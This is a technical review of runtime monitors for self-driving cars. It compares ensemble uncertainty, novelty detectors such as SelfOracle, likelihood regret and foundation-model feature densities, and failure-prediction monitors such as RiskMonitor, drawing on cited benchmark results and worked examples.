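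The software converts each path into a desired speed and takes the variance of the 128 speeds as its uncertainty. A safety rule makes the car brake if the variance exceeds 0.4. On LAV, a CARLA benchmark set in two towns absent from the training data, the rule raised the driving score from 76.4 to 78.1. Wintel and colleagues report this as a 1.7% gain, but it is strictly 1.7 points on a scale that combines route completion with penalties for infractions. Over 27 evaluations, the scores had standard deviations of 5 and 4 points, so the gain could be due to chance.

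On a second benchmark with denser traffic, the score fell slightly, from 62.6 to 61.9, because the car ran out of time more often. Collisions with vehicles fell from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, or about four fewer over the benchmark's 54 kilometres. Yet Wintel and colleagues report that the variance exceeded 0.4 in fewer than 0.001% of roughly 700,000 frames, or at most seven. Braking in so few frames seems unlikely to have prevented four collisions, so either the percentage is wrong or much of the difference is luck.

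The 128 paths also differ from an ensemble's outputs because they all come from one network, and their spread reflects the variety of driving in its training data. Wintel and colleagues examined the 100 moments of highest uncertainty and found that 83 involved other traffic, for example at junctions or during lane changes. Such moments are common in training but remain uncertain because nobody knows what the other driver will do. They say that variance alone cannot separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. EnDfuser is therefore evidence that a car can use uncertainty with little computation, but only weak evidence that it can detect a shift.

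*SUPER-AD* (Ryu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) deliberately models only aleatoric uncertainty. Its network maps the road from above and estimates, for each pixel, the probability p that the car can drive there. It then computes a safety score, p(1 − H) + 0.5H, which moves p closer to 0.5 the higher its entropy H in bits. A probability of 0.9 becomes a score of about 0.71, and the planner judges each path by its lowest-scoring pixel. The method achieved state-of-the-art results on a benchmark of difficult real scenes. By Kendall and Gal's argument, however, it cannot reliably detect kinds of scene missing from its training data.

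### How much variety an ensemble needs

Using disagreement to detect a shift depends on the networks differing on inputs unlike their training data, and shared components reduce those differences. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) tested this with simulated walking robots. Each network in the ensemble received a different random part of the sensor readings. After a sudden change in the sensors, the ensemble adapted and recovered nearly all of its earlier performance. An ensemble whose networks all received the full readings collapsed and did not recover. Hiding some inputs from each of a car's networks might make them differ in a similar way, but each network would then have less information in normal driving.

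*Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) examined an ensemble that predicts the effects of a robot's actions and whose members all share one frozen encoder. The members disagreed most when the lighting changed. Unfamiliar sequences of actions raised disagreement only slightly, while changes in friction, a slippery floor and a sluggish arm did not raise it or even lowered it. The paper classes the lighting change as pure covariate shift and the changes in friction as concept shift, because with changed friction the same action has a different result in what looks like the same situation.

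This result supports the view as far as covariate shift goes, since even an ensemble with little variety responded to the lighting. But disagreement between networks would not reveal black ice that looks like wet asphalt, because every network would receive a familiar image and predict the same normal braking distance.

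## The view that a separate monitor should compare inputs with the training data

The networks in an ensemble learn from the same recordings, so they can agree on the same wrong answer. This worries engineers who build runtime monitors, which check during a drive whether another component's output is reliable. They argue that when a network misreads a scene, its confidence estimate may also be wrong, because it computes both from the same features. If fog blurs the edges a network uses to find cars, it also distorts the values used to estimate uncertainty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network trained on pedestrians, cars, trucks and cyclists that confidently classifies a deer as a car.

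Engineers who hold this view would add a separate monitor that receives the same image as the driving network and computes a novelty score, which measures how much the image differs from the training data. The monitor needs the training images but not the driving network's internals, so a carmaker could use it with a network whose supplier keeps those secret. It is also trained without examples of the shift. Stocco and Calzana (2019) argue in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* that this is necessary, because engineers who had images of the unexpected conditions would already have used them to train a better driving network.

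The drawback is that such a monitor responds to the image and not to the driving task. It too would miss black ice that looks like wet asphalt, and an odd-coloured sky could trigger a false alarm. Other researchers therefore train monitors on the driving network's errors.

### Reconstruction error and SelfOracle

The simplest novelty score comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. An autoencoder trained only on sunny roads should rebuild sunny roads well and a snowstorm badly. The score is the reconstruction error, which is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixel values, averaged over the image.

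Stocco and Calzana's monitor, SelfOracle, raises an alarm when this error exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, SelfOracle records the errors on normal driving images and fits a gamma distribution to them, a curve for positive quantities with a long right tail. The engineer chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms, which determines the threshold on the fitted curve. In one of their examples, the curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average error is 15/392, or 0.038. About 5% of normal images exceed a threshold of 0.056, and about 1% exceed one of 0.065. On the road, SelfOracle averages the error over the last few frames before comparing it with the threshold, so that a single odd frame does not trigger the alarm.

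Stocco and Calzana tested this in a driving simulator with three steering networks on three tracks. Each network drove in normal, sunny conditions and in seven others that combined darkness, rain, snow and fog. An alarm counted as correct if it came in a three-second window that ended at least four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. With the 5% threshold, the best autoencoder gave a warning before 405 of 526 crashes and road departures, or 77%. It also raised false alarms in 12% of the uneventful windows in unusual conditions and in 4.6% of those in normal conditions, or roughly one a minute in normal driving. The paper's introduction gives the 77% alongside a false alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions, which the detailed results don't support. At the stricter threshold, the false alarm rate in normal conditions fell to 0.2%, but the share of crashes and departures with a warning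 also fell, to 56%.

Only 28% of the alarms in unusual conditions came before a crash or a road departure. Many of the others presumably went off in rain or darkness that was unfamiliar but that the steering network could handle. Warnings came up to six seconds ahead, but Stocco and Calzana caution that this may be partly because the simulator made the weather worse gradually.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes the main criticism of SelfOracle, which is that its only link to the driving network is the shared training set. A scene can be hard to drive in even if its image is easy to reconstruct. Supporters of separate monitors accept this limitation in order to keep the monitor independent of the driving network. There is some evidence that the link is useful. In *Self Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for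 Autonomous Perception*, Lohdefink (2020) found a strong rank correlation between an autoencoder's mismatch score and the quality of a segmentation network's output.

A more basic problem is that autoencoders can be good at reconstructing images unlike those they were trained on. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) cites earlier work that found variational autoencoders, a probabilistic type that SelfOracle also uses, can reconstruct such images perfectly. The reconstruction error then stays low, so the monitor raises no alarm.

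### Why a foreign image can look more likely than a training image

A generative model gives every possible image a probability density, called its likelihood, and training raises the likelihood of the training images. Unfamiliar images can still get higher likelihoods than familiar ones, which makes low likelihood an unreliable sign of novelty. In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) trained a variational autoencoder on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and calculated how many bits per pixel value it needed to encode different kinds of image, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs needed 4.12 bits on average, photographs of house numbers 3.63 and constant images only 2.49. Each image has 3,072 values, so the average difference between CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers was about 1,500 bits per image, or a factor of 2 to the power of 1,500 in likelihood.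 Using low likelihood to detect house numbers gave an AUROC of 0.16, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Two other types of generative model also gave house numbers the higher likelihood.

A biased coin helps explain this. If it lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but that sequence almost never occurs, because nearly every real sequence has about 600 heads. Similarly, a plain grey image has a high likelihood because each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours, even though no training photograph looked like that. Xiao and colleagues mention a similar hypothesis, that generative models favour images of low complexity. This would be a serious weakness in a car, because fog removes contrast and detail, so a likelihood monitor could rate a foggy street as more normal than a clear one.

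Their remedy, likelihood regret, measures how much the model's fit to an image improves when its code is tuned to that one image. A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which proposes a range of codes for the image, and a decoder, which turns codes back into images. The method keeps the decoder fixed, starts from the encoder's proposal and adjusts it step by step until the image's likelihood stops rising:

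LR(x) = L(x; best code for x) − L(x; encoder's code for x).

Here L is a lower bound on the logarithm of the likelihood, since the exact value is too hard to compute. Suppose optimisation raises L from −9,000 to −8,960 for a clear street and from −7,000 to −6,600 for a foggy one (the numbers are invented). The foggy street has the higher likelihood both before and after, but its regret is 400 against 40, because the encoder was not trained on fog and its first proposal was poor. On house numbers, the AUROC rose from 0.16 to 0.88. The method needs a separate optimisation for every image, which is awkward for a camera that delivers many frames a second.

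Goyal, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring perception reliability in autonomous driving*, compared these scores on camera data from driving. Reconstruction error could not separate familiar from unfamiliar images in all their scenarios. Likelihood regret did fairly well, as did SSD, a method that learns features from unlabelled images and measures distances between them. Both scores were highly correlated with a depth-estimation network's error. These results support using a separate monitor but count against basing it on reconstruction error, the simplest method.

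### Density in the features of a pretrained model

Comparing features instead of pixels has since become the more promising approach. Nitsch and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to their object classifier's outputs for each class, then flagged objects whose outputs lay far from the distribution of the predicted class. This adds almost no computation, but it requires access to the classifier. A classifier that has only learned to separate cars from cyclists may also discard the information that makes an image unusual.

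*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025), a study from Continental and several universities, uses features from a vision foundation model, a large network that others have already trained on a broad collection of images. The model's encoder turns a street scene into 512 or more numbers, which are its features. The monitor runs the encoder once on every training image, learns which feature values are common, and scores each new image by how common its features are.

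One way to describe the common values is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of K bell-shaped clouds. The score of an image with features f is

c(f) = log Σ π_k · N(f | μ_k, Σ_k),

where the sum runs over the K clouds, π_k is the share of training images in cloud k, μ_k is its centre, Σ_k describes its width and direction, and N is the normal density. A high score means a familiar image.

Suppose there are only two features and two clouds, both with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The first cloud holds 60% of the training images, mostly narrow streets, and is centred on (0, 0). The second holds 40%, mostly wide avenues, and is centred on (4, 0). A new image of a narrow street in clear air has the features (1, 0). Its squared distance is 1 from the first centre and 9 from the second, so the clouds contribute 0.6 × 0.0965 = 0.0579 and 0.4 × 0.0018 = 0.0007 to the density. The total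 is 0.0586, and the score is its natural logarithm, −2.8. Fog then moves the features of the same street to (1, 4). The squared distances become 17 and 25, so the total density falls to 0.00002 and the score falls to −10.8. With a threshold of −5.5, which accepts about 95% of normal images here, the monitor accepts the clear street and flags the foggy one.

The other main method is a normalizing flow, a network that learns a reversible map g from the features f to a standard normal distribution. The density of f is the normal density at g(f) times the factor by which g stretches space at f. If a single feature has a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in training, the flow learns to subtract 11 and divide by 0.5, which stretches space by a factor of 2. A value of 11.5 then maps to 1 and has a density of 0.48, while 14 maps to 6 and has a density of 0.00000001. A real flow stacks several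 layers. Each layer rescales and shifts half of the features by amounts that depend on the other half, so the flow can follow shapes that a few clouds fit poorly. Keser and colleagues also tried three simpler scores: the average similarity to all training images, the similarity to their mean, and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training features.

### What the feature monitors detected

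The reference images came from Cityscapes, a dataset of German street scenes, and the normal test images came from its validation set. The shifted images were Cityscapes scenes with artificial fog, rain or lens flare, and real scenes from Indian roads. For real bad weather, Keser and colleagues used ACDC, which pairs each foggy, dark, rainy or snowy scene with a clear one from the same place. They used the clear images as the reference. ACDC is the fairest test of weather detection because the camera and the streets stay the same.

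The table gives the FPR95 in per cent for one version of each foundation model with a flow, so lower numbers are better.

| Shifted images | Grounding DINO | CLIP | DINO | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light artificial fog | 36 | 67 | 52 | 83 |
| Dense artificial fog | 0 | 21 | 9 | 54 |
| Artificial lens flare | 5 | 47 | 33 | 80 |
| Artificial rain | 0 | 4 | 0 | 35 |
| Real fog | 8 | 4 | 35 | 46 |
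| Real night | 2 | 23 | 27 | 31 |
| Real rain | 35 | 22 | 58 | 58 |
| Real snow | 4 | 3 | 34 | 28 |
| Indian roads | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Grounding DINO, a model trained to find objects that match a text description, did best overall and did very well on night and snow images. It did much worse on real rain, where the monitor accepted 35% of the images as normal, although it detected all of the artificial rain. Keser and colleagues point out that the artificial images show drops on the lens, while ACDC's rain images mostly show wet roads after the rain. The best result on real rain, an FPR95 of 14%, came from combining CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, with the simple one-class boundary instead of a flow.

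The Indian images differ from the German ones in traffic, buildings, weather and camera all at once, so the near-perfect figures for India don't show which of these differences the monitor detected.

Keser and colleagues also compared their monitors with scores taken from inside a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. These are AUROC values:

| Score | Needs the network's internals or outputs | Dense artificial fog | Artificial rain | Inserted objects |
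|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO features, flow | No | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 features, flow | No | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 features, flow | No | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet Swin-B features, flow | No | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Gradient norm | Yes | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Entropy | Yes | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Energy | Yes | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The energy score, which combines the network's raw class scores into one number, did no better than guessing, and entropy was only somewhat better. That fits the claim that a network can be wrong about its own confidence. But the gradient norm, which measures how much an image would change the network's weights, reached 0.98 on fog and 0.99 on rain. It is computed from the same segmentation network, so the network contained information about the weather that the entropy and energy scores did not capture. Gradient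 norms failed only on the inserted objects, which are a semantic shift.

The comparison also leaves out deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, the methods that supporters of predictive uncertainty recommend. It therefore shows that a good separate monitor beats several low-compute scores from a single network, but not that the monitor beats an ensemble.

Foundation models may not be necessary to detect changes in weather. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, an older collection of labelled photographs, detected dense fog about as well as CLIP's network of the same type, with an AUROC of 0.93 against 0.94. (The paper's short comparison gives CLIP 0.86, but in the full results that figure is for the one-class boundary.) The foundation models' broader training helped more with new objects. On inserted objects, a Swin-B network had an FPR95 of 53% after ImageNet training and 2% after Grounding DINO's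 training.

An autoencoder trained only on Cityscapes produced much worse features than any of these. Its AUROC on artificial rain was between 0.52 and 0.63 with every scoring method Keser and colleagues applied.

### Keeping only the familiar images

A monitor is more useful if the images it flags are also the ones on which the driving network fails. To test this, Keser and colleagues took segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, ran them on the Indian images, and ranked those images by their familiarity to the Grounding DINO monitor. They measured segmentation quality by mean intersection over union (mIoU). The intersection over union for a class is the number of pixels that both the network and the human labels assign to the class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. The mIoU is the average over all classes.

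| Indian images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6 | 45.9 | 34.2 |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7 | 46.8 | 35.4 |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.9 | 48.4 | 36.6 |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.4 | 50.5 | 38.4 |

Quality rose at every step for all three networks, although the monitor had no information about their errors. This is good evidence that unfamiliarity and error are related. But the relation looks modest, because discarding three quarters of the images improved the ResNet-50 network's result by less than 6 points. Keser and colleagues did not compare this with filtering by the network's own entropy, so it is unclear how much of the gain required a separate monitor.

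This experiment also conflicts with the detection results. At the threshold that accepts 95% of German images, the same monitor rejects almost every Indian one. A car using that threshold in India would sound its alarm almost constantly, and its engineers would need Indian images to set a new threshold that keeps the most familiar quarter of them.

The computation is manageable but not negligible. On a data-centre graphics card, the larger Grounding DINO encoder processed 16 full-size images a second and the smaller one 27, while CLIP's encoders processed 31 to 64. Keser and colleagues suggest checking only every few frames or shrinking the images. A monitor that checks often could use a sequential test to combine evidence from many frames.

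### Features that ignore the weather

An encoder that gives foggy and clear streets similar features can help a network recognise streets, but a monitor can't use those features to detect fog. In the two-cloud example, suppose the encoder has learned to disregard fog almost completely, so that the foggy street lands on (1, 0.5) instead of (1, 4). The foggy street's score is then −3.0, barely below the clear street's −2.8, and the monitor passes it. The training of many foundation models encourages this. DINO and DINOv2, for instance, train on copies of the same photograph with altered colour and sharpness, and learn to give all the copies similar features.

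DINOv2 may have performed weakly because its features describe the place and leave out the viewing conditions, although Keser and colleagues did not test this. It would explain why the DINOv2 monitor flagged nearly all the Indian images but accepted 54% of the images with dense fog and 80% of the images with lens flare. Another possible reason is that DINOv2's training data included both Cityscapes and ACDC, so the encoder had already been trained on images of European streets in bad weather.

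The older DINO is a counterexample, because it learned in a similar way and accepted only 9% of the images with dense fog. Ignoring the weather should also help Grounding DINO find objects, yet it detected weather best. This may be because its monitor used features from three encoder layers. Earlier layers usually keep more information about contrast and texture, which fog changes.

The choice of encoder matters a great deal, and engineers cannot make it from the training data alone. Keser and colleagues compared 19 encoders and highlighted the ones that did best on the shifted images. They also describe setting the alarm threshold with a few normal and a few shifted examples. The monitor learns without examples of the shift, but engineers still use them to select and adjust it. In a fairer test, engineers would choose the encoder using fog and rain, then report its results on a different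 kind of shift.

### Forecasting the past

A monitor for a trajectory-forecasting network has to detect when the recent motion of nearby vehicles is unfamiliar. The forecasting error would be a useful signal, but the car can't compute it until it has observed the motion it forecast. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, instead split the recorded past in half and train a second decoder to predict the later half from the earlier one. The car has already recorded the later half, so it can compute this decoder's error right away. The original forecaster's encoder stays frozen, so the forecaster's predictions do not change.

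The novelty score is the size of a gradient rather than the prediction error itself:

S = ‖∇_h L_past‖,

where L_past is the decoder's loss on the later half and h is the input to its last layer. The gradient measures how sharply the loss would change if h changed slightly. Suppose the decoder predicts a position with a standard deviation of 2 metres and misses by 2 metres. Apart from a constant, its loss is 2²/(2 × 2²) + ln 2, or 1.19. If it predicts with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres and misses by 0.97 metres, the loss is again 1.19. But the gradient with respect to the predicted position is the miss divided by the variance, which is 0.5 in the first case and 3.9 in the second. The gradient can therefore pick out a confident mistake that the loss treats like an honest doubt.

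Shifts is a large dataset of real traffic whose test set adds new cities, rain, sleet and snow. On it, the gradient score had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.57 for the best earlier method, a Gaussian mixture fitted to a forecaster's features. Robust imitative planning, the ensemble method of Filos and colleagues, scored between 0.51 and 0.53, and five networks did slightly worse than one. Ensemble disagreement therefore did poorly on these real shifts. An AUROC of 0.71 is hardly good either, since the detector still ranks 29% of the pairs of a shifted and a normal scene in the wrong order.

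The method's performance depended almost entirely on using the gradient. When De Vita and colleagues used the loss on the later half as the score instead, the AUROC was 0.51, and the reconstruction error of an ordinary autoencoder gave 0.50. The task also mattered, because the last-layer gradient of that autoencoder gave only 0.51.

The detector was trained on 10,000 collision-free drives in a highway simulator and tested on 1,000 safe drives and 1,000 that ended in a collision. One second before impact, its AUROC was 0.96 at both intersections and roundabouts, compared with 0.64 and 0.85, respectively, for an autoencoder. Every method scored at least 0.99 on merging. The detector's score took 3 to 4 milliseconds to compute, fast enough for a car that updates its plan ten times a second. These results are much better than those on Shifts, but the simulated traffic is far simpler, and a second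 before impact the vehicles may already be moving in ways that no safe drive contains.

The method is not fully independent of the forecaster, as a separate monitor is meant to be, because it uses the forecaster's encoder and can miss changes that the encoder ignores. On a third dataset, Argoverse, De Vita and colleagues removed all left turns, all right turns or all fast driving before training. When the missing manoeuvres returned in the test, the AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.79, but the unfamiliar trajectories often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the opposite of the result on Shifts. The researchers suspect that training did not converge properly after they had removed so much data. If the direction can reverse, an engineer needs examples of the shift to find out whether a high or a low score should trigger the alarm.

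## The view that a monitor should predict errors, not unfamiliarity

A novelty monitor tuned on images of German streets flags almost every image of an Indian street, whether or not the driving network's output is wrong. A third group of researchers thinks a monitor should predict errors instead, because people are injured by wrong outputs rather than by unfamiliar images. They train the monitor on the driving network's own mistakes, so its score estimates the chance that the network is wrong on a given input, familiar or not.

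Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, take this argument from a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and others, who point out that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are dangerous. For example, a detector can miss a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van on a clear day, even though the sight is familiar.

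Engineers often call this kind of self-checking "introspection", though some also use the word for novelty detection. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman write in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* that an alert can hand control back to the driver or, if the car drives without a human on standby, start a manoeuvre that minimises risk.

### Building a monitor from a detector's mistakes

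Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, built such a monitor for Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector:

1. They trained the detector on 60% of a labelled dataset and then froze it.
2. They ran it on another 20% of the images. These had to be new to the detector, because a network makes unusually few mistakes on its own training images.
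3. They calculated the detector's mAP separately for each frame and marked the worst k% of frames as failures. The engineer chooses k.
4. They trained a small network to predict the mark from the detector's internal activations.

The remaining 20% served as the test set. On the road, the monitor needs no labels because its only input is numbers the detector already computes.

Those numbers come from the last layer of the detector's image encoder. In the larger of the two encoders, this layer produces 2,048 maps, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. The monitor receives the mean, maximum and standard deviation of every map, 6,144 numbers in all. The mean alone would not distinguish a map with the values 0, 0, 0 and 8 from one with 2, 2, 2 and 2, but their maxima are 8 and 2 and their standard deviations are 3.5 and 0.

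On KITTI, a German driving dataset, the monitor's AUROC was 0.90 with the smaller encoder and 0.85 with the larger one. On BDD100K it was 0.82 and 0.80. In the same tests, using the detector's low average confidence as the warning gave an AUROC of about 0.66 on BDD100K and at most 0.36 on KITTI. A value below 0.5 means the detector tended to be more confident on the frames where it did worst.

Keser and Knoll (2026) point out in *LFA* that a per-frame mAP can hide a missed object because it averages over classes. If a detector finds all the vehicles in a frame and nine of ten pedestrians, with no false boxes, its mAP is about 0.95. The frame then counts as a success even if the tenth pedestrian is in the road. Keser and Knoll instead mark a frame as failed if the detector misses any labelled object. Their monitor combines features from four stages of the encoder and learns how much weight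 to give each.

| Monitor's input | KITTI, DETR | KITTI, Faster R-CNN | BDD100K, DETR | BDD100K, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores only | 0.854 | 0.735 | 0.798 | 0.701 |
| Last stage | 0.891 | 0.793 | 0.774 | 0.697 |
| Last stage, weak activations removed | 0.887 | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.699 |
| Four stages | 0.912 | 0.842 | 0.805 | 0.716 |

These AUROC values cover two detectors, Faster R-CNN and the newer DETR. The two last-stage methods come from earlier work by Yatbaz and others, including *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024). On BDD100K, which has more varied weather and light, both methods did slightly worse than a monitor trained on confidence scores alone, and the four-stage monitor beat that monitor by less than 0.02. Internal features were therefore much less useful on the more varied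 dataset. Keser and Knoll ran the older methods themselves, so a comparison by someone without a competing method would be welcome.

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) applies the approach to a lidar detector and uses a narrower label, under which a frame fails only if the detector misses a road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. The monitor summarises the activations of four successive frames, half a second apart, so that it can follow a developing problem such as a cyclist disappearing behind a truck. Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704.

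The TRIM monitor had to flag 24% of the good frames to catch half of the failures. On the test set of 918 failed frames and 5,101 good ones, that meant 459 correct alarms and about 1,220 false ones. To catch 95% of the failures, it had to flag 76% of the good frames. Its developers recommend it as a supporting signal alongside other evidence, and it raises too many false alarms to be used for much more than that.

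### What the failure label teaches the monitor

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) show in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* that a monitor can score well without learning much about danger. They demonstrate this by changing the label while keeping the driving model fixed.

Advani and colleagues began with LaneSegNet, a network that draws a map of nearby lanes from camera images. They paired each predicted lane with a real one and marked a frame as failed if the average gap between the paired lines exceeded half a metre. A monitor using LaneSegNet's internal features predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.78. They left out frames in which no predicted lane matched a real one, because there was no gap to measure. In the other frames, a missed lane doesn't add to the gap, so the monitor isn't trained to recognise missed lanes.

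They then tried several labels on VAD, an end-to-end planner that turns camera images into a path for the next three seconds. One monitor received VAD's internal planning features. The other received only the planned path, the car's own motion and the route command, such as "turn left". These are their AUROC values:

| What counts as a failure | Internal features | Path, motion and command |
|---|---|---|
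| Average distance from the human driver's path above 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 |
| More than 1 m to the side of the human's path after 3 s | 0.875 | 0.909 |
| Final heading more than 10° from the human's | 0.910 | 0.922 |
| Touching a road boundary that the human did not touch | 0.780 | 0.818 |
| Passing within 1 m of a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.705 | 0.703 |

The label closest to a collision was the hardest to predict. The easier labels measure disagreement with a human driver, and much of that disagreement may be harmless. After three seconds, 79% of VAD's planned positions were more than a metre ahead of or behind the human's, while 32% were more than a metre to the side. A monitor trained on average distance therefore mostly learns to predict when VAD will drive faster or slower than the human did.

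The heading label is even more misleading. Large heading errors occur mostly in turns, so the route command alone predicted them with an AUROC of 0.795. Among strongly curved paths, every monitor performed close to chance. The monitors had learned to recognise turns, which is of little help in detecting when a particular turn is going wrong.

Advani and colleagues found that adding the internal features to the second monitor did not measurably improve it for any label they tried this on, and the same was true for LaneSegNet. A good failure monitor, like a separate novelty monitor, may therefore not need access to the network's internals.

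### Errors that matter to the plan

Suppose a planner gives "keep going" a cost of 1 and "brake" a cost of 3 on an empty road, and chooses the plan with the lower cost. In one frame, the detector places a parked car behind the vehicle two metres too far to the left. Both costs stay the same, and the vehicle correctly keeps going. In another frame, the detector misses a pedestrian crossing 20 metres ahead. The true cost of keeping going is now 100, but the planner still calculates 1 and does not brake.

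Keser and Knoll's label marks both frames as failures if the misplaced box overlaps the real parked car too little to count as a match. A monitor trained on that label would learn to treat the two frames as equally bad. TRIM's corridor excludes the parked car, but it would also exclude a motorcycle approaching quickly from the side.

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the planner's cost function should determine which errors count. They applied this to forecasts of how other vehicles will move. Suppose the network predicts that a neighbouring car will stay in its lane. If that car turns into the autonomous car's lane, the cost rises and the detector should raise an alarm. If it turns away, the forecast is just as wrong, but the cost falls and no alarm is needed.

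The detector needs no training. It draws M possible futures from the forecasting network and calculates the planner's cost in each. When the predicted moment arrives, it calculates the actual cost and raises an alarm if this is at least as high as all but n of the M predicted costs. With M = 59 and n = 0, the actual cost has to match or exceed every prediction. If the actual cost is not in the top 5% of the predicted distribution, this can happen only if all 59 samples fall below the top 5%, and the probability of that is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. An engineer can limit this kind of false alarm without any data.

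Farid and colleagues labelled 2,568 stretches of simulated driving by hand and found harmful forecasting errors in 3.5% of them. Their cost-based detector had an AUROC of 0.946 on this test, against 0.693 for a likelihood detector, which raised an alarm whenever another road user's motion was unlikely under the forecast. A plain threshold on the time to collision reached 0.864, so a good part of the gain came from measuring danger. On recordings of human driving without collisions, the likelihood detector flagged 58.5% of the cases and the cost-based detector about 6%.

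The guarantee applies to the top 5% of costs, which may not match the errors a person would call harmful, so it is weaker than it sounds. When Farid and colleagues set the detector to miss at most 5%, it missed 13.9% of the errors they had labelled. The best setting treated roughly the top 35% of costs as abnormal.

This detector would not help the pedestrian in the example either. It calculates the actual cost from the car's perception, and a pedestrian the perception network never detects adds nothing to that cost. A trained monitor can avoid this problem during training, when human labels show where everyone was.

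### RiskMonitor

Xiong and colleagues built RiskMonitor, a trained monitor of this kind for end-to-end planners, including VAD and the older UniAD. Such planners are already trained with a collision loss, a penalty that is positive when the planned path comes too close to another road user's true path. RiskMonitor predicts whether this penalty will be positive at any point in the next three seconds. It does not predict the size of the penalty, which ignores speed and so is a poor measure of how bad a crash would be.

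With a safety distance of one metre, 8.1% of UniAD's plans and 7.7% of VAD's counted as collisions. Many of these were probably close passes, because by the planners' own measures only 0.61% of UniAD's plans and 0.35% of VAD's hit something three seconds ahead.

The planner represents the car's plan and each nearby road user as separate vectors of numbers. The first version of the monitor, RiskMonitor-T, compares the plan's vector with all the others and outputs a probability of collision. The second, RiskMonitor-G, also receives the distances between the planned path and each road user's predicted path at six moments. It gives every road user a separate risk score and adds the highest one to the result, since hitting any one of them is a collision. The planner stays frozen in both versions.

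These are AUROC values on driving sequences from nuScenes, a dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, that were not used for training:

| Method | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the final positions planned by five networks | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.64 | not tested |
| Rule: does the plan overlap a predicted path? | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| The same rule, with five networks voting | 0.82 | 0.70 |
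| RiskMonitor-T | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| RiskMonitor-G | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Disagreement among five planners predicted collisions poorly, although the planners shared their perception layers, which limited how much they could disagree. The simple overlap rule did surprisingly well on UniAD, and most of RiskMonitor-G's advantage over RiskMonitor-T came from the added distances. At a threshold that caught half of the collisions, 63% of RiskMonitor-G's alarms were correct on UniAD and 47% on VAD.

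These results are hard to reconcile with those of Advani and colleagues, who reached only about 0.70 on VAD with a similar one-metre label and the same dataset. Their monitors did not receive the predicted paths of other road users, which may explain why they scored lower than RiskMonitor-G. It does not explain why they scored lower than RiskMonitor-T, because one of their monitors used VAD's vectors for nearby road users. The two teams also drew the boxes around objects differently and trained different networks, but nobody has yet tested which of these differences matters.

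Xiong and colleagues also let the alarm stop the car in a simulator that stages dangerous encounters. UniAD's collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7% with RiskMonitor-G and to 33.3% with the overlap rule. Every scenario was dangerous, so the test could not measure how often the car would brake unnecessarily on an ordinary drive.

### When the monitor meets the same shift

The main objection to failure prediction is that the monitor is also a neural network, so covariate shift can make it unreliable too. If its examples of failure all come from clear days, its training doesn't determine what it outputs in fog, and it may fail to predict the detector's errors there.

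Rahman and colleagues tested this by training both the detector and the monitor on one dataset and running them on another. The table gives the monitor's AUROC:

| Trained on | Tested on | Smaller encoder | Larger encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | 0.902 | 0.846 |
| KITTI | BDD100K | 0.856 | 0.825 |
| BDD100K | BDD100K | 0.820 | 0.795 |
| BDD100K | KITTI | 0.696 | 0.587 |

The monitor trained on KITTI's German images worked well on BDD100K's American ones, but the monitor trained on BDD100K did badly on KITTI. With the larger encoder it was hardly better than average confidence, at 0.566. This is odd, because BDD100K is more varied and should have prepared the monitor better. One possible reason is that BDD100K includes images taken at night and in rain, on which a detector trained on KITTI's clear daytime images fails so badly that the bad frames are easy to pick out.

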